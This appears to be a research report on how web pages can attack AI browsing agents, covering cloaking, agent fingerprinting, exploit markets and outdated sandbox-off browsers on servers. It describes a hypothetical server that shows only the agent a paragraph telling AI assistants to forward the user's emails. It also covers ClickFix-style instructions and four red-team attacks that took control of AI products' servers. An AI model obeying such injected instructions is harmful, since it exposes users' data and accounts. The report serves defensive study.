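Correcting for cloaking makes little difference to estimates for the years up to 2007. One attacking page in a thousand becomes 1.08 in a thousand, and the original estimate could be wrong by a factor of three anyway. The correction matters more for later crawls. In May 2012 Barracuda found drive-by downloads on 39 of the 25,000 most popular domains, a monthly rate of 0.16%. If sites cloaked against Barracuda as often as they had against Google in 2010, the true number was about 76 (39 / 0.515), or 0.30%.

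This example is rough, because attackers who blocked Google's addresses may not have known Barracuda's. Google's shares are also uncertain in both directions. *c* is too high if some sites with only a reputation signal may have loaded content from a malware server that was offline that day. But if Google had never caught the malware server, the site is missing from the data, which makes *c* too low. The number of missing sites probably grew, since attackers were replacing their servers faster. The median lifetime of a domain that distributed malware fell from over a month between 2007 and 2009 to two hours in October 2010.

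In 2007, the Honeynet Project opened about 30,000 adult URLs with Firefox and found no attacks. Multiplying zero to correct for missed attacks still gives zero, so the useful figure is the highest attack rate that could easily have produced that result. If attacks occur independently at a rate of 3/*n*, a crawl of *n* pages will meet at least one about 95% of the time. Finding none in 30,000 pages therefore suggests a rate below about 0.01%. If 48.5% of attacks had been invisible to the crawler, that limit would have been 0.019%. The real limit is higher in both cases because malicious pages cluster, which means attacks aren't independent.

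### Other ways to hide from a scanner

Besides address blocking, Rajab and colleagues measured sites that sent malware only after a click, usually on a fake antivirus warning. Google knew of one site distributing fake antivirus software in January 2007 and 4,230 in September 2010, though these were still only about 2% of the sites that distributed malware. When the team made its virtual machines click on 210,000 pages of this type, the machines downloaded 40% more malware. An agent that clicks can therefore receive malware that a passive crawler misses.

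Attackers also wrote code to defeat browser emulators such as Thug. Malicious scripts tested for small quirks of Internet Explorer that emulators tended to get wrong, and hid the exploit under more and more layers of obfuscation. In early 2007 the typical page made about 20 JavaScript function calls before its first exploit. In December 2009 it made about 70,000. For one flaw in Internet Explorer, the median rose from 7 calls in March 2010 to 813 in July, although the exploit itself needs few. Of the sites flagged by Google's emulator or its virtual machines, 60.3% were flagged by both, 30.4% by the virtual machines alone, and 9.3% by the emulator alone. A count from an emulator alone, like that of Foley and colleagues, may therefore miss many attacks as well as include false alarms.

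Phishing sites, which imitate a real site to collect passwords, also cloak. For *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) put 2,380 test phishing sites online, each on a new .com domain, to measure the effect of cloaking directly. Each site used one of six filters, modelled on those in real phishing kits, to choose what to show based on the visitor's request. The team reported the sites to ten anti-phishing organisations and monitored the results.

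| *PhishFarm* test sites | With cloaking | Without cloaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successfully crawled | 61.4% | 97.4% |
| Blocked in any browser | 23.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time until blocked | 238 minutes | 126 minutes |
| Average requests per site | 162 | 334 |

The strength of *PhishFarm* is that the researchers knew the true number of phishing sites, which Google never could. Browsers blocked about half of the plain phishing sites, and cloaking halved that share. Anyone estimating the total from browsers' blocklists would have to multiply the number of blocked plain sites by about 2.0 and the number of blocked cloaked sites by about 4.3. These figures depend on how well six filters represent what real attackers use. They also cover only reported sites, and unreported ones would presumably have lasted longer.

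By 2016, attackers no longer had to build these filters themselves. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) examined ten cloaking services that operated in the criminal underground and were used for search-engine manipulation and malicious advertising. Such services try to identify genuine visitors from signs in the browser, the network and the context of the visit. An attacker without particular skill could therefore show different pages to different visitors well before browsing agents existed.

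### Can a site recognise an agent?

An IP address is less useful for recognising an agent than it was for recognising Google's scanners, because an agent running on the user's computer uses the user's home connection. Its browser also often identifies itself as an ordinary copy of Chrome. Sites that want to recognise agents look at finer details, which together make up a fingerprint.

Wang and colleagues recorded such details for 1,000 runs by each of seven agents and a total of 546 runs by 56 students. They then trained a classifier to identify the visitor and measured its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A high score means that the classifier is usually right when it names a kind of visitor and that it finds most visitors of that kind.

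A classifier using browser traits such as fonts, screen size and time zone had an F1 score of about 0.8. It confused Atlas, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use because all three produced the same traits on the same Mac. Classification using behaviour had a score above 0.999. People move the mouse along a path, but every agent's pointer jumped straight to its target. Some agents pasted text or filled in fields without typing, and those that typed left less than ten milliseconds between keystrokes on average. ChatGPT agent sometimes reported running on a Mac and then pasted text with the Windows and Linux shortcut.

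The near-perfect score depends on the classifier having been trained on the same task. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a new task, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, and at least 0.93 with browser traits added. The classifier also had only eight possible answers, and its human data came from undergraduates at one university.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with more kinds of evidence. They compared six agent systems with people and with three conventional crawlers. Besides behaviour, they used the timing of requests, the headers a browser sends with each request, and the message it sends to open an encrypted connection. Their test pages included a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and a quiz whose hidden labels contradicted the visible answers. Such tasks can show whether an agent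 works from the page's code or from what is on the screen. Using all the evidence, a simple decision tree identified every type of visitor with 100% accuracy. Gemini and Claude looked almost identical on the network and could be distinguished only by how they used the mouse and keyboard.

Identifying agents would be harder on a live website. The agents in both studies followed the researchers' prompts on the researchers' pages, while a live site would also get visits from agents that the classifier had not been trained on. Identification also takes time. Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of just over 60% after three requests, and Wang and colleagues' classifier improved for about a minute before levelling off.

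A hostile site could manage with much less accuracy, though. Its scripts can change the page after it has loaded, so it doesn't have to recognise the agent at the first request. Mistakes also do the attacker little harm. A person mistaken for an agent sees some odd text and probably closes the tab, while an agent mistaken for a person is one missed opportunity. An attacker hiding from Google had more to fear from a mistake, since more than 400 million people a week used data from Google's scanners.

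### What sites send to agents now

Most of the evidence so far on how sites treat agents concerns refusals. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) sent two agents and several conventional crawlers to 2,000 popular websites and counted the pages that the server refused to send. Sites refused to send their first page to the agents about as often as to the conventional crawlers (5.3% to 8.1% of the time for agents, 6.0% to 8.1% for crawlers).

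The difference came on later pages. Among sites where the crawler reached at least six pages, refusals for a Chromium browser controlled by standard automation software rose from 0.2% on the first page to 10.4% on the next five. Refusals for the agents didn't rise, which seems mainly to be because neither agent used that software to move around a site. In the case study by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free blocking tools likewise fully stopped only one of seven agents, Manus, which identifies itself.

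A site may recognise an agent and still let it in. In the crawls by Sakib and colleagues, hidden elements of bot-checking services appeared on 17% to 24% of the agents' pages, so many sites were running some kind of check. The study counted a page as refused only if the server returned one of two error codes. If a site had recognised the agent and sent it a different page, that visit would have counted as a success.

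The agents received different content from the other visitors, partly because of their own actions. On the same URLs, they encountered trackers belonging to 1.5 to 1.7 times as many outside organisations as a conventional crawler did. Their instructions were to clear anything that blocked the page, and in a separate crawl that logged clicks, one of the agents explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once. In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, pages loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click. Most of these were advertising domains, and advertising carried many of the drive-by downloads of 2007 and 2012. An agent that accepts every cookie banner therefore runs more third-party code than it needs to, even if nobody is targeting it.

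The agents also stayed longer. On pages that both visited, the median visit lasted 26.6 seconds for the agent built on Browser Use and 6.8 seconds for the human participants. A script that waited fifteen seconds, the longest delay that the Washington team allowed for in 2005, would run during most of the agent's visits but after most of the human visits had ended.

### Pages meant only for agents

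An attacker in 2010 had nothing to gain from a crawler, and being detected could put the site on a blocklist, so it was best to show the crawler a clean page. The hotel agent has live accounts, so an attacker who recognises it has a reason to show it the hostile page and everyone else the clean one.

Suppose an attacker controls the server that hosts the blog post about the Lisbon neighbourhood. The server sends the agent a version with an added paragraph instructing AI assistants to forward the user's emails. If the user later opens the same address to find out what went wrong, the server sends the ordinary post, as it does to a security crawler checking the address for a blocklist. Because no human will receive the added paragraph, the attacker doesn't need to make it invisible, so it can reach agents that work from screenshots as well as those that read the page's code. An attacker can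 also use browser traits to choose an exploit for the version that is running.

Cloaking requires control of the server, or of a script or advertisement in the page. Someone who only posts a review on a travel site has no such control, so other guests and the site's moderators will see the same review as an AI agent does.

The two fingerprinting studies show that sites can recognise agents, and criminals have been selling cloaking for a decade. Kang and colleagues report that website owners already serve misleading content to bots they detect, to protect their material from scraping. Wang and colleagues mention serving agents a different version of the site as one possible defence. Neither study looked for hostile pages that change their content for agents, and Sakib and colleagues counted refusals, which wouldn't reveal such pages. There is therefore no rate for attacks shown only to agents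 to compare with Google's figures for cloaking against its scanners.

Ordinary crawlers are also poorly suited to supplying one. In the correction above, *c* is the share of attacks that the crawler can't see, and for pages meant only for agents it could be close to 1. If it were 0.99, the count would need multiplying by 100, and if it were exactly 1, the crawler would see no attacks and there would be no count to correct. A low count from a conventional scanner is therefore weak evidence of how common these attacks are. A check inside the agent's own browser is better placed to detect them because it examines the copy of the page that the agent received. An operator investigating an incident needs that copy to have been saved, since opening the address again may return a different page.

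### Should agents hide, or identify themselves?

The evidence that agents can avoid recognition by passing as people is mixed. Fayolle and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that measures against detection often make agents easier to detect. For example, when Wang and colleagues ran the open-source agent Skyvern on a Mac in California, it reported a New York time zone and a false screen size, and it reported the same values on Linux. These alterations gave Skyvern a fingerprint that no other visitor had, whereas other agents on the same Mac looked alike.

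Sakib and colleagues tested each disguise separately on a conventional crawler. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate rose between the first page of a site and the next five.

| Crawler | Rise in refusals |
| --- | --- |
| Chromium with standard automation software | 10.1 |
| The same, with an invented browser profile | 9.3 |
| The same, with clicks and simulated mouse movement | 9.8 |
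| The same, with modified automation software | 1.8 |

Inventing a profile and imitating human mouse movements barely helped, but removing the traces of the automation software did help. So disguise can work, at least against the checks that popular sites used in autumn 2026. The makers of those checks can also study the modified software, so the advantage may not last. Even a perfect disguise would only get the agent the page a person sees, which may still contain a poisoned review.

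The opposite proposal is that agents should identify themselves. With Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which is much harder to fake than a name in a header. An honest site can then admit the agents it trusts and apply its own rules to them. But a hostile site can also read the signature, and then no longer needs a classifier to detect the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that the scheme is voluntary and that an agent may choose which requests to sign. The hotel agent could sign its requests to the travel site, where the user has an account, but not those to an unknown blog. The blog then couldn't use a signature to identify the agent, although the agent's fingerprint may still reveal it.

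Under either proposal, an attacker can still use cloaking to show a different page to anyone who checks from another machine, unless the checker looks like the target. Rajab and colleagues recommended scanning suspicious sites a second time from addresses that the attacker doesn't know, and comparing the results. The equivalent for agents would be to open the same page with a real agent and with a person's browser. The scanner should probably run the actual product, since an imitation is likely to contain contradictions like those that revealed that Skyvern was automated. It would also have to work slowly, since Rajab and colleagues advised limiting requests from the unknown addresses because each one makes them more visible to the attacker.

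## How common are browser exploits today?

Cloaking makes the old counts too low, but the bigger problem with using them now is that they mostly describe attacks on unpatched copies of Internet Explorer 6. Hardly anyone runs that browser today, and those exploits would fail on a current copy of Chrome. The old estimate of one attacking page in a thousand can't be adjusted to give a rate for 2026, because both browsers and the business of attacking them have changed.

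### The exploit-kit market

The exploit-kit business was thriving in 2012, when *Manufacturing Compromise*, by Grier, Ballard and colleagues, analysed 77,000 malicious URLs from Google and a public list. Many led to an exploit kit, and one kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the URLs. A visitor opened a hacked page, which redirected the browser through several others to the kit's server. The kit checked the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins, then sent an exploit that matched them. If the exploit worked, the kit installed whatever program its customer had chosen.

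Blackhole's customers didn't need to know anything about browser flaws. Its makers rented out a ready-made server for between $50 an hour and $500 a month, including hosting and new exploits. Customers could also buy traffic. One service paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and sent the visitors on to Blackhole. According to screenshots of Blackhole's control panel, it infected 9% to 14% of visitors, close to the success rates Royal found for such kits. At those prices, the traffic for each newly infected computer cost between 0.6 and 3.3 cents, so attacking strangers could be profitable.

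Exploit kits relied on about one visitor in ten running software with an unpatched flaw, often Java, Flash or a PDF reader. Chrome stopped running the Java plug-in in 2015, and Adobe withdrew Flash at the end of 2020. Browsers also began to update themselves, which Google says Chrome has done in the background since 2008. As a result, kits that used published flaws worked on fewer and fewer visitors. Sandboxes then meant that kits using new flaws needed at least two for each attack.

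New flaws are also poorly suited to mass attacks. If an exploit is on thousands of hacked sites, a security crawler will probably find it within days, and the browser's maker can then fix the flaw for everyone. The same exploit may keep working for months if an attacker uses it on only a few chosen people.

### Asking the visitor to do it

Many attackers stopped exploiting browser flaws and began tricking users instead. In a ClickFix attack, a page shows a fake CAPTCHA or error message and tells the visitor to "fix" it by pressing Windows+R, pasting, and pressing Enter. The page's script has already copied a command to the clipboard, so these steps run the command, which downloads malware. The browser sandbox can't stop this because the command runs outside the browser with the user's permissions.

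ClickFix relies on the visitor following instructions, much like the attacks of 2005 that needed the visitor to accept an ActiveX control. A honeyclient that ignores instructions would miss both. An agent can open the Windows Run box only if it controls the whole desktop rather than just a browser tab. If it does, the attack's success depends on whether the model follows the page's instructions. For an agent, ClickFix is therefore closer to prompt injection than to an exploit, and patching the browser doesn't protect against it.

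### Zero-days in 2025 and 2026

Attackers still use exploits. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws of all kinds that attackers used in 2025 before a patch was public. Google's threat researchers had counted 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a historic low and a marked fall from 2021 and 2022, while operating systems accounted for 44%.

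Charrier and colleagues think the low share shows that browser defences are working. They add that attackers have become better at hiding, which may have reduced the number of browser attacks detected.

How attacks now work also affects the count, because a full attack may use a browser flaw only for its first step. In every 2025 sandbox escape that Charrier and colleagues examined, the attackers relied on a component of the operating system or the hardware. One chain against Android phones used one flaw in Chrome's renderer, one in the graphics chip's software library and one in the chip's driver. A tally by product would list only the first as a browser flaw, though the whole attack began with a web page.

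The number of exploited zero-days in Chrome alone looks steady. Codekeeper's *Google Patches Eight Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited Throughout 2025* lists eight for that year, four of them in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Eight is nearly Google's total for all browsers, so the two counts probably classify some flaws differently. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* that the 2026 count had also reached eight by 10 November. Google received an anonymous report of the eighth on 6 November and had released a fix by the 10th.

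One exploit can be used against a single person or a million, so eight flaws a year could mean any number of attacks. Knowing who has the exploits gives a better idea of how widely they are used. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the means to install it, than to traditional state espionage groups. Financially motivated criminals used nine, up from five in 2024, but many of their exploits were for business software. A government that buys an exploit to read a dissident's phone has little reason to use it against the general public.

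### How two iPhone kits spread

Exploits can pass from one owner to another, though. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone exploit kit through three owners in a single year. The Coruna kit contained 23 exploits in five complete chains, for iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. A page with the kit first checked that the visitor was using a real iPhone, then identified the model and iOS version and loaded the matching exploit for WebKit, Safari's browser engine.

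In February 2025, a surveillance vendor's customer was using parts of the kit in highly targeted attacks. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the kit in many hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops and local services, but attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a very large number of fake finance sites and were attacking any vulnerable iPhone, anywhere in the world. Their version searched for cryptocurrency wallets and notes containing phrases such as "bank account".

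The security company iVerify estimated that the criminals had hacked about 42,000 devices, according to the news story *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*. iVerify based the estimate on connections to one of the kit's control servers, which a partner with access to network traffic had counted. SecurityWeek reports that iVerify called the attacks the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones. The number is still small compared with 2012, when, by Royal's rough estimate, drive-by downloads on 58 popular sites infected 1.6 million people in a month.

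In January 2024, Apple fixed the newest WebKit flaw that Coruna exploited, so the victims in late 2025 were running software nearly two years out of date. The criminals' campaign was an n-day attack, meaning it used flaws that already had patches. Counts of new zero-days don't include such attacks.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes the second, newer kit, which chained six flaws, several of them zero-days, and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. From November 2025, different groups used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The Saudi campaign used a site that imitated Snapchat. The Ukrainian campaign, by the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, again relied on hacked websites and continued into March 2026. Its malware copied messages, passwords, wallet data and Safari's cookies from the phone, then stopped running.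 Apple fixed the last of the flaws in iOS 26.3.

Some of these groups seem not to have fully understood the tools they were using. One version of the Saudi site sent the exploit for iOS 18.7 to every iPhone, whatever version of iOS the phone was running. If a visitor arrived in Chrome, the page tried to reopen itself in Safari. Google's researchers infer from this that the group had no exploit for Chrome.

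Neither kit would have worked on the hotel agent if the agent ran in desktop Chrome. They still matter here because in both cases an expensive exploit reached people who attack indiscriminately. With Coruna, this took less than a year.

None of these sources measured the share of web pages that attack a current browser. They count flaws, campaigns and hacked phones, so they don't provide a new figure to replace the one-in-a-thousand estimate. The 2022 scan by Foley and colleagues doesn't provide one either, because it imitated an old version of Internet Explorer. For a fully updated desktop browser, the share is very low, but the exact figure is unknown.

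### AI and the supply of flaws

Since early 2026, AI models have been finding browser flaws much faster than people did. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. A single Chrome update in September fixed 230 flaws, one of which attackers were already using (Markovic, 2026, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*).

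Mozilla has had similar results with its Firefox browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws that an Anthropic model found, including one that involved a table with more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many random inputs to make it crash, had missed that flaw for years. Several others were sandbox escapes. To look for these, the model could change the code of Firefox's sandboxed process, as if an attacker had already taken it over, and then try to break into the rest of the browser. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

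These totals are weak evidence of whether browsers are getting safer. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against using counts of published flaws as a measure of security. Companies don't have to publish flaws they find themselves, and Mozilla now lists individually the memory bugs it used to group together. When a model finds a flaw and Mozilla fixes it, attackers can no longer use it once the fix has reached users.

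### From patch to exploit

Until users install a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled person a lot of time, and few attackers had such people. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested whether a model could do it instead. Given 18 recent Firefox patches, Claude Mythos Preview built eight exploits that ran code of its choosing, without human help. From 21 patches to the Windows kernel, for which it had no source code, it built eight exploit chains that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off. Anthropic notes that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

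The most worrying result for browsers comes from GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. It is good enough at hacking that Z.ai delayed releasing its weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to attack the current version of Firefox. They used only information that was public when each version came out.

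GLM 5.3 built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit was a web page that could steal a file from anyone who opened it, even if they clicked on nothing. The same access could expose saved passwords and session cookies. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

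Two details make this less alarming. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it, so the next attacker would have to find another. The $1,000 also excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment.

Similar attacks on Chrome, which cost about as much, failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. They expected a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released within days.

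Open-weight models, which attackers can run without a provider to refuse their requests, are several months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Firefox experiment, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. So by the summer, attackers can probably use open-weight models to do whatever the best closed models can do to Chrome this winter.

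### Faster releases

Browser makers have responded by shipping fixes sooner. Chrome has issued security updates weekly since 2023, and Google is now testing two a week. In *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced that major versions would also come every two weeks from September, instead of every four. Firefox also moved to a faster cycle in September, and Ament and colleagues describe its updates as weekly.

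To estimate how much this could help, suppose an attacker starts writing an exploit on the day of a release, using a fix that will arrive in the next one, and every user installs each update at once. The exploit then works from the day it is finished until the next release.

| Time between releases | If the exploit takes 48 hours to write | If it takes 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
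| 3.5 days | 1.5 days | 3 days |

Doubling the pace of releases cuts the window by 70% against the slower attacker, but by only 54% against the faster one. If exploits take a few hours to write, the attacker has nearly the whole interval between releases, however short it is. Real windows are longer. Google says fixes typically take weeks to reach most users unless they are serious enough to go straight into the current version, and people put off restarting their browsers. To remove the delay from restarting, Google is developing a way to replace Chrome's renderers and other background processes one at a time while the browser runs. On Macs, Chrome already restarts itself to install an update if no browser windows are open.

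Ament and colleagues also want browser makers to keep security fixes private until the updates containing them are ready to ship. Mozilla already hides its security bug reports until most users have the update, but GLM 5.3 didn't need those reports because it could work from the published fixes.

### Will exploits become common again?

On the evidence so far, exploits for up-to-date browsers are rare, and attackers mostly save them for chosen victims. The number of known Chrome zero-days hasn't risen, even though AI models that can find flaws have been available for much of 2026. Defenders have those models too, usually earlier and with better access to the code, and each flaw they remove makes a full exploit chain harder to assemble. Chrome's survival in the Epoch AI experiment fits this view. So does the popularity of ClickFix, since criminals would have little reason to ask people to paste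 commands if they could infect them directly.

The argument for the opposite view is that mass attacks could be profitable. Blackhole's customers paid up to $500 a month to infect about one visitor in ten. An exploit for each weekly Firefox release would cost over $4,000 a month at Ament and colleagues' price, but it should work on nearly every visitor who runs the targeted version. If 100,000 of them opened the page during the week, the exploit would cost a cent per victim. That is within the range that criminals paid for traffic in 2012, and stolen cookies for a mail or bank account may be worth far more. Coruna suggests that at least one criminal group is ready to attack iPhones on this scale when it gets the means. A steady count of zero-days would not rule out such attacks, because an exploit developed from a public fix may not qualify as a zero-day.

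The second view seems more plausible for Firefox and for browsers that lag behind on updates than for an up-to-date Chrome. It depends on attackers being able to keep finding sandbox escapes, and the one used in the Firefox experiment no longer exists.

Repeating the old crawls could settle much of this. Researchers would open the same large sample of pages in the current version of a browser and in the previous one. They would use home internet connections so that attackers couldn't easily recognise the crawler. Attacks that succeeded only on the older version would mean that criminals were exploiting the patch gap on a large scale. If three million pages produced no attacks on either version, the rate would probably be below one in a million, though that limit would be somewhat higher if attacks cluster as they used to. The crawler would also have to check for stolen files and cookies,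 since malware like DarkSword's can take them without staying on the device.

One earlier sign would be the time between a public fix and the first attack that uses it, which browser makers could publish for every exploited flaw. Another would be an advertisement for an exploit kit for rent that works on a week-old version of Chrome. The clearest warning would be a successful repeat of the Epoch AI experiment on Chrome, with an open-weight model and at a similar price, because most browsers that agents use share Chrome's code.

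## Are automated browsers easier to exploit than people's browsers?

Many automated browsers are easier to exploit than people's browsers, either because nobody has updated them or because their sandbox is off. Chrome installs security fixes by itself on a person's computer, but on a server an engineer usually has to install them and may have reasons to delay.

### Why automated browsers fall behind

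A program that controls a browser relies on details that can change from one version to the next. Google's *Chrome for Testing* describes a "fundamental mismatch" between the needs of ordinary users and those of developers who run automated tests. Users are safest with the newest version, but developers want the browser to stay the same from one test to the next. Google therefore publishes a version of Chrome for developers that never updates itself.

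Puppeteer, Google's library for controlling Chrome from a program, comes with a specific version of Chromium, the only one it is guaranteed to work with. Installing security patches on the server doesn't update that copy, as Musch, Kirchner and colleagues point out in *Server-Side Browsers* (2022). Some automated browsers no longer get updates at all. The developer of PhantomJS, once the most popular automated browser, stopped developing it in 2018, but people had downloaded it nearly 14 million more times by the time Musch and colleagues checked.

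Operators often add their own delay to browser updates. They pack the browser and everything it needs into a container image, a fixed copy from which they start each new instance. Li and Wang of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, a security research group, report in their *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* (2026) that some teams prefer old, long-tested images because a new browser might display pages differently. Updating has become easier. Selenium's *The two-week Flutter* calls Chrome's faster releases a "non-event" for users of the automation tool, because current versions of Selenium match the browser and its driver automatically. But an image keeps the same browser version until somebody rebuilds it.

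Another reason the sandbox is often off is that Chrome can fail to start in a container with it on. On Linux, Chrome builds the sandbox from namespaces, which give a process a restricted view of the system, and seccomp, which limits the requests a process can make to the kernel. Some container platforms withhold the permissions Chrome needs for this, to guard against attackers breaking out of the container. The quickest fix is a launch option that turns the sandbox off, and Li and Wang say many teams use it.

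Playwright, Microsoft's counterpart to Puppeteer, made running Chromium without its sandbox the default because, its developers wrote in the change, most users who struggled with the sandbox ended up turning it off anyway. The documentation still listed the sandbox as off by default in February 2024, when a user, jamesbraza (2024), quoted it in a bug report. Playwright's ready-made container image also runs the browser as root, Linux's most powerful account, for which the sandbox isn't available. The developers recommend against opening untrusted websites with this image, and tell people who crawl the web to create a separate user and apply a seccomp profile. A browsing agent opens untrusted websites all the time, so its developer needs both of these protections, but the simplest command starts the image without them.

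The problem can also arise without a container. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, restricts the namespaces that the sandbox needs, which affects copies of Chromium that people build or download themselves. Chromium's instructions list turning off this restriction for the whole machine as the easiest solution, followed by a safer one that exempts only Chromium.

Without the sandbox, an attacker may need only one flaw, as with Internet Explorer 6. Site isolation also protects much less, because code that can read the browser's files can look there for every site's cookies. Running the browser in a container still confines the attacker, but it doesn't protect the agent's sessions, which are in the same container.

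### A survey of browsers on servers

Many websites open addresses that strangers supply, for instance to preview a link or check whether a page is malicious. Musch and colleagues gave such websites the addresses of their own pages to find out how old the browsers on the websites' servers were.

In March 2021 the team's crawler visited the 100,000 most popular websites and gave them web addresses that led to the team's monitoring server. It entered the addresses in web forms, substituted them for other addresses in the requests that pages made, and reported them as the page it had just come from (the referrer). Each address was unique, so the team could tell from a visit which site had reacted and where the crawler had put the address.

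The crawler reached about 79,000 of the sites and submitted 2.5 million forms. Afterwards, 4,850 domains (about 6% of those reached) requested one of the addresses. Most used simple programs that download a page without running its scripts. On 760 domains, at least one visitor ran the monitoring page's script and so was using a real browser, though some of these visitors could have been administrators who had found the address in their logs.

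To exclude people, Musch and colleagues counted a visit as automated only if it came within three minutes. They doubled this limit for each of four signs of automation that a visit showed, such as a browser identified as running on Windows when other data indicated Linux. They also left out Google's search crawler, which would have dominated the results. That left 532 distinct requests from 254 domains, including 69 technology sites, 57 business sites and 8 government sites.

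A browser sends its version with each request, but operators can change this, and about a quarter of the automated visitors sent details that contradicted each other. The team's script therefore tested for 590 JavaScript features to help identify the version. For example, Chrome gained WeakRef in version 84 and AggregateError in version 85, so a copy with WeakRef but not AggregateError must be version 84. If the features and the version details the browser sent indicated different versions, the team used the newest to avoid overstating how outdated the browser was.

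| Most common browsers, March 2021 | Released | Requests (of 532) | Public exploit code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome 88 | January 2021 | 100 | No |
| Chrome 86 | October 2020 | 84 | Yes |
| Chrome 85 | August 2020 | 95 | Yes |
| Chrome 84 | July 2020 | 150 | Yes |

Chrome 89 had come out the day before the crawl began, so Chrome 88 was the newest version anyone could reasonably expect, but only 19% of the requests came from it. The team found that 405 of the 532 requests (76%) and 168 of the 254 domains (66%) used a version with public exploit code. More than half of the browsers had not been updated in over six months. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 51 sent a browser, and over half of those were vulnerable.

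These figures leave out some browsers that a capable attacker could have exploited. The team counted a version as vulnerable only if both the full details of a flaw and code demonstrating it were public, which was true of Chrome 86 and earlier. It counted Chrome 87 as safe, although an attacker could have worked out its flaws from later patches. That standard was reasonable in 2021, but it would be too lenient now that AI models can do this work.

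Running a vulnerable version doesn't prove that an attack would have achieved much. Musch and colleagues didn't attempt any attacks, for legal and ethical reasons, and acknowledge that they couldn't see whether a browser ran in an isolated network or a restricted virtual machine. Testing features also couldn't detect security fixes added to an old version, though few operators are likely to add them. About two-thirds of the sites ran browsers with well-documented flaws, but an unknown share of those had some other protection.

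### Four attacks on AI products

Li and Wang did attack the browsers they found. They tested several AI products that open web pages on their own servers, presented the results at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, and described four cases in the February 2026 white paper. The affected products, which they don't name, have more than a billion users in total.

| Case | What should have kept the hostile page out | Browser | Browser sandbox | Result |
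| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AI search product | A list of permitted websites | Chrome 120 | Off | Control of the server |
| 2. Screenshot feature of an AI product | A list of permitted websites | An older version | On | Code ran inside the sandbox and reached an internal cloud service |
| 3. AI product that opens links from a conversation | A filter that removed scripts | Chrome 121 | Not stated | Control of the server |
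| 4. Hidden crawler of an AI search product | A check that refused the address | Chrome 122 | Off | Control of the server |

In the first case, the list of permitted sites failed because the product checked only the first address. A large search site on the list forwards visitors to other websites, so a link that began there could end on the researchers' page. In the second case, the product trusted its own domain. One feature summarised web pages and another published the summaries, so the researchers could use the two together to place their code on a page that the screenshot feature would open.

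The second case also shows that updating one browser can leave another exposed. The feature that read web pages used the latest version of its browser, but the screenshot feature used a separate, older one. A company that checked only the first browser would have concluded that its software was up to date.

In the third case, the product removed script tags before opening a page, but HTML has other ways to run JavaScript. A protection in Chrome's JavaScript engine then stopped Li and Wang's first attempt, and they needed another known flaw to get around it. They don't mention having to escape the browser sandbox, which suggests that it was off here too.

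The fourth product appeared to have refused the researchers' address, but three days later a browser from the same company opened the page. The company had an undocumented crawler that, when idle, visited addresses users had previously asked about. The check covered the feature that users could see but not the crawler. Musch and colleagues ignored automated browsers that took this long, so they would have missed this visit, and their 254 domains are probably an undercount.

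In the second case, the researchers' code ran in the browser, but an active sandbox stopped it from reading a system file. The code could still send requests over the network, and nothing blocked the browser's access to the internal network. It reached the cloud provider's metadata service, which provides a machine's configuration details and can issue credentials for other cloud services.

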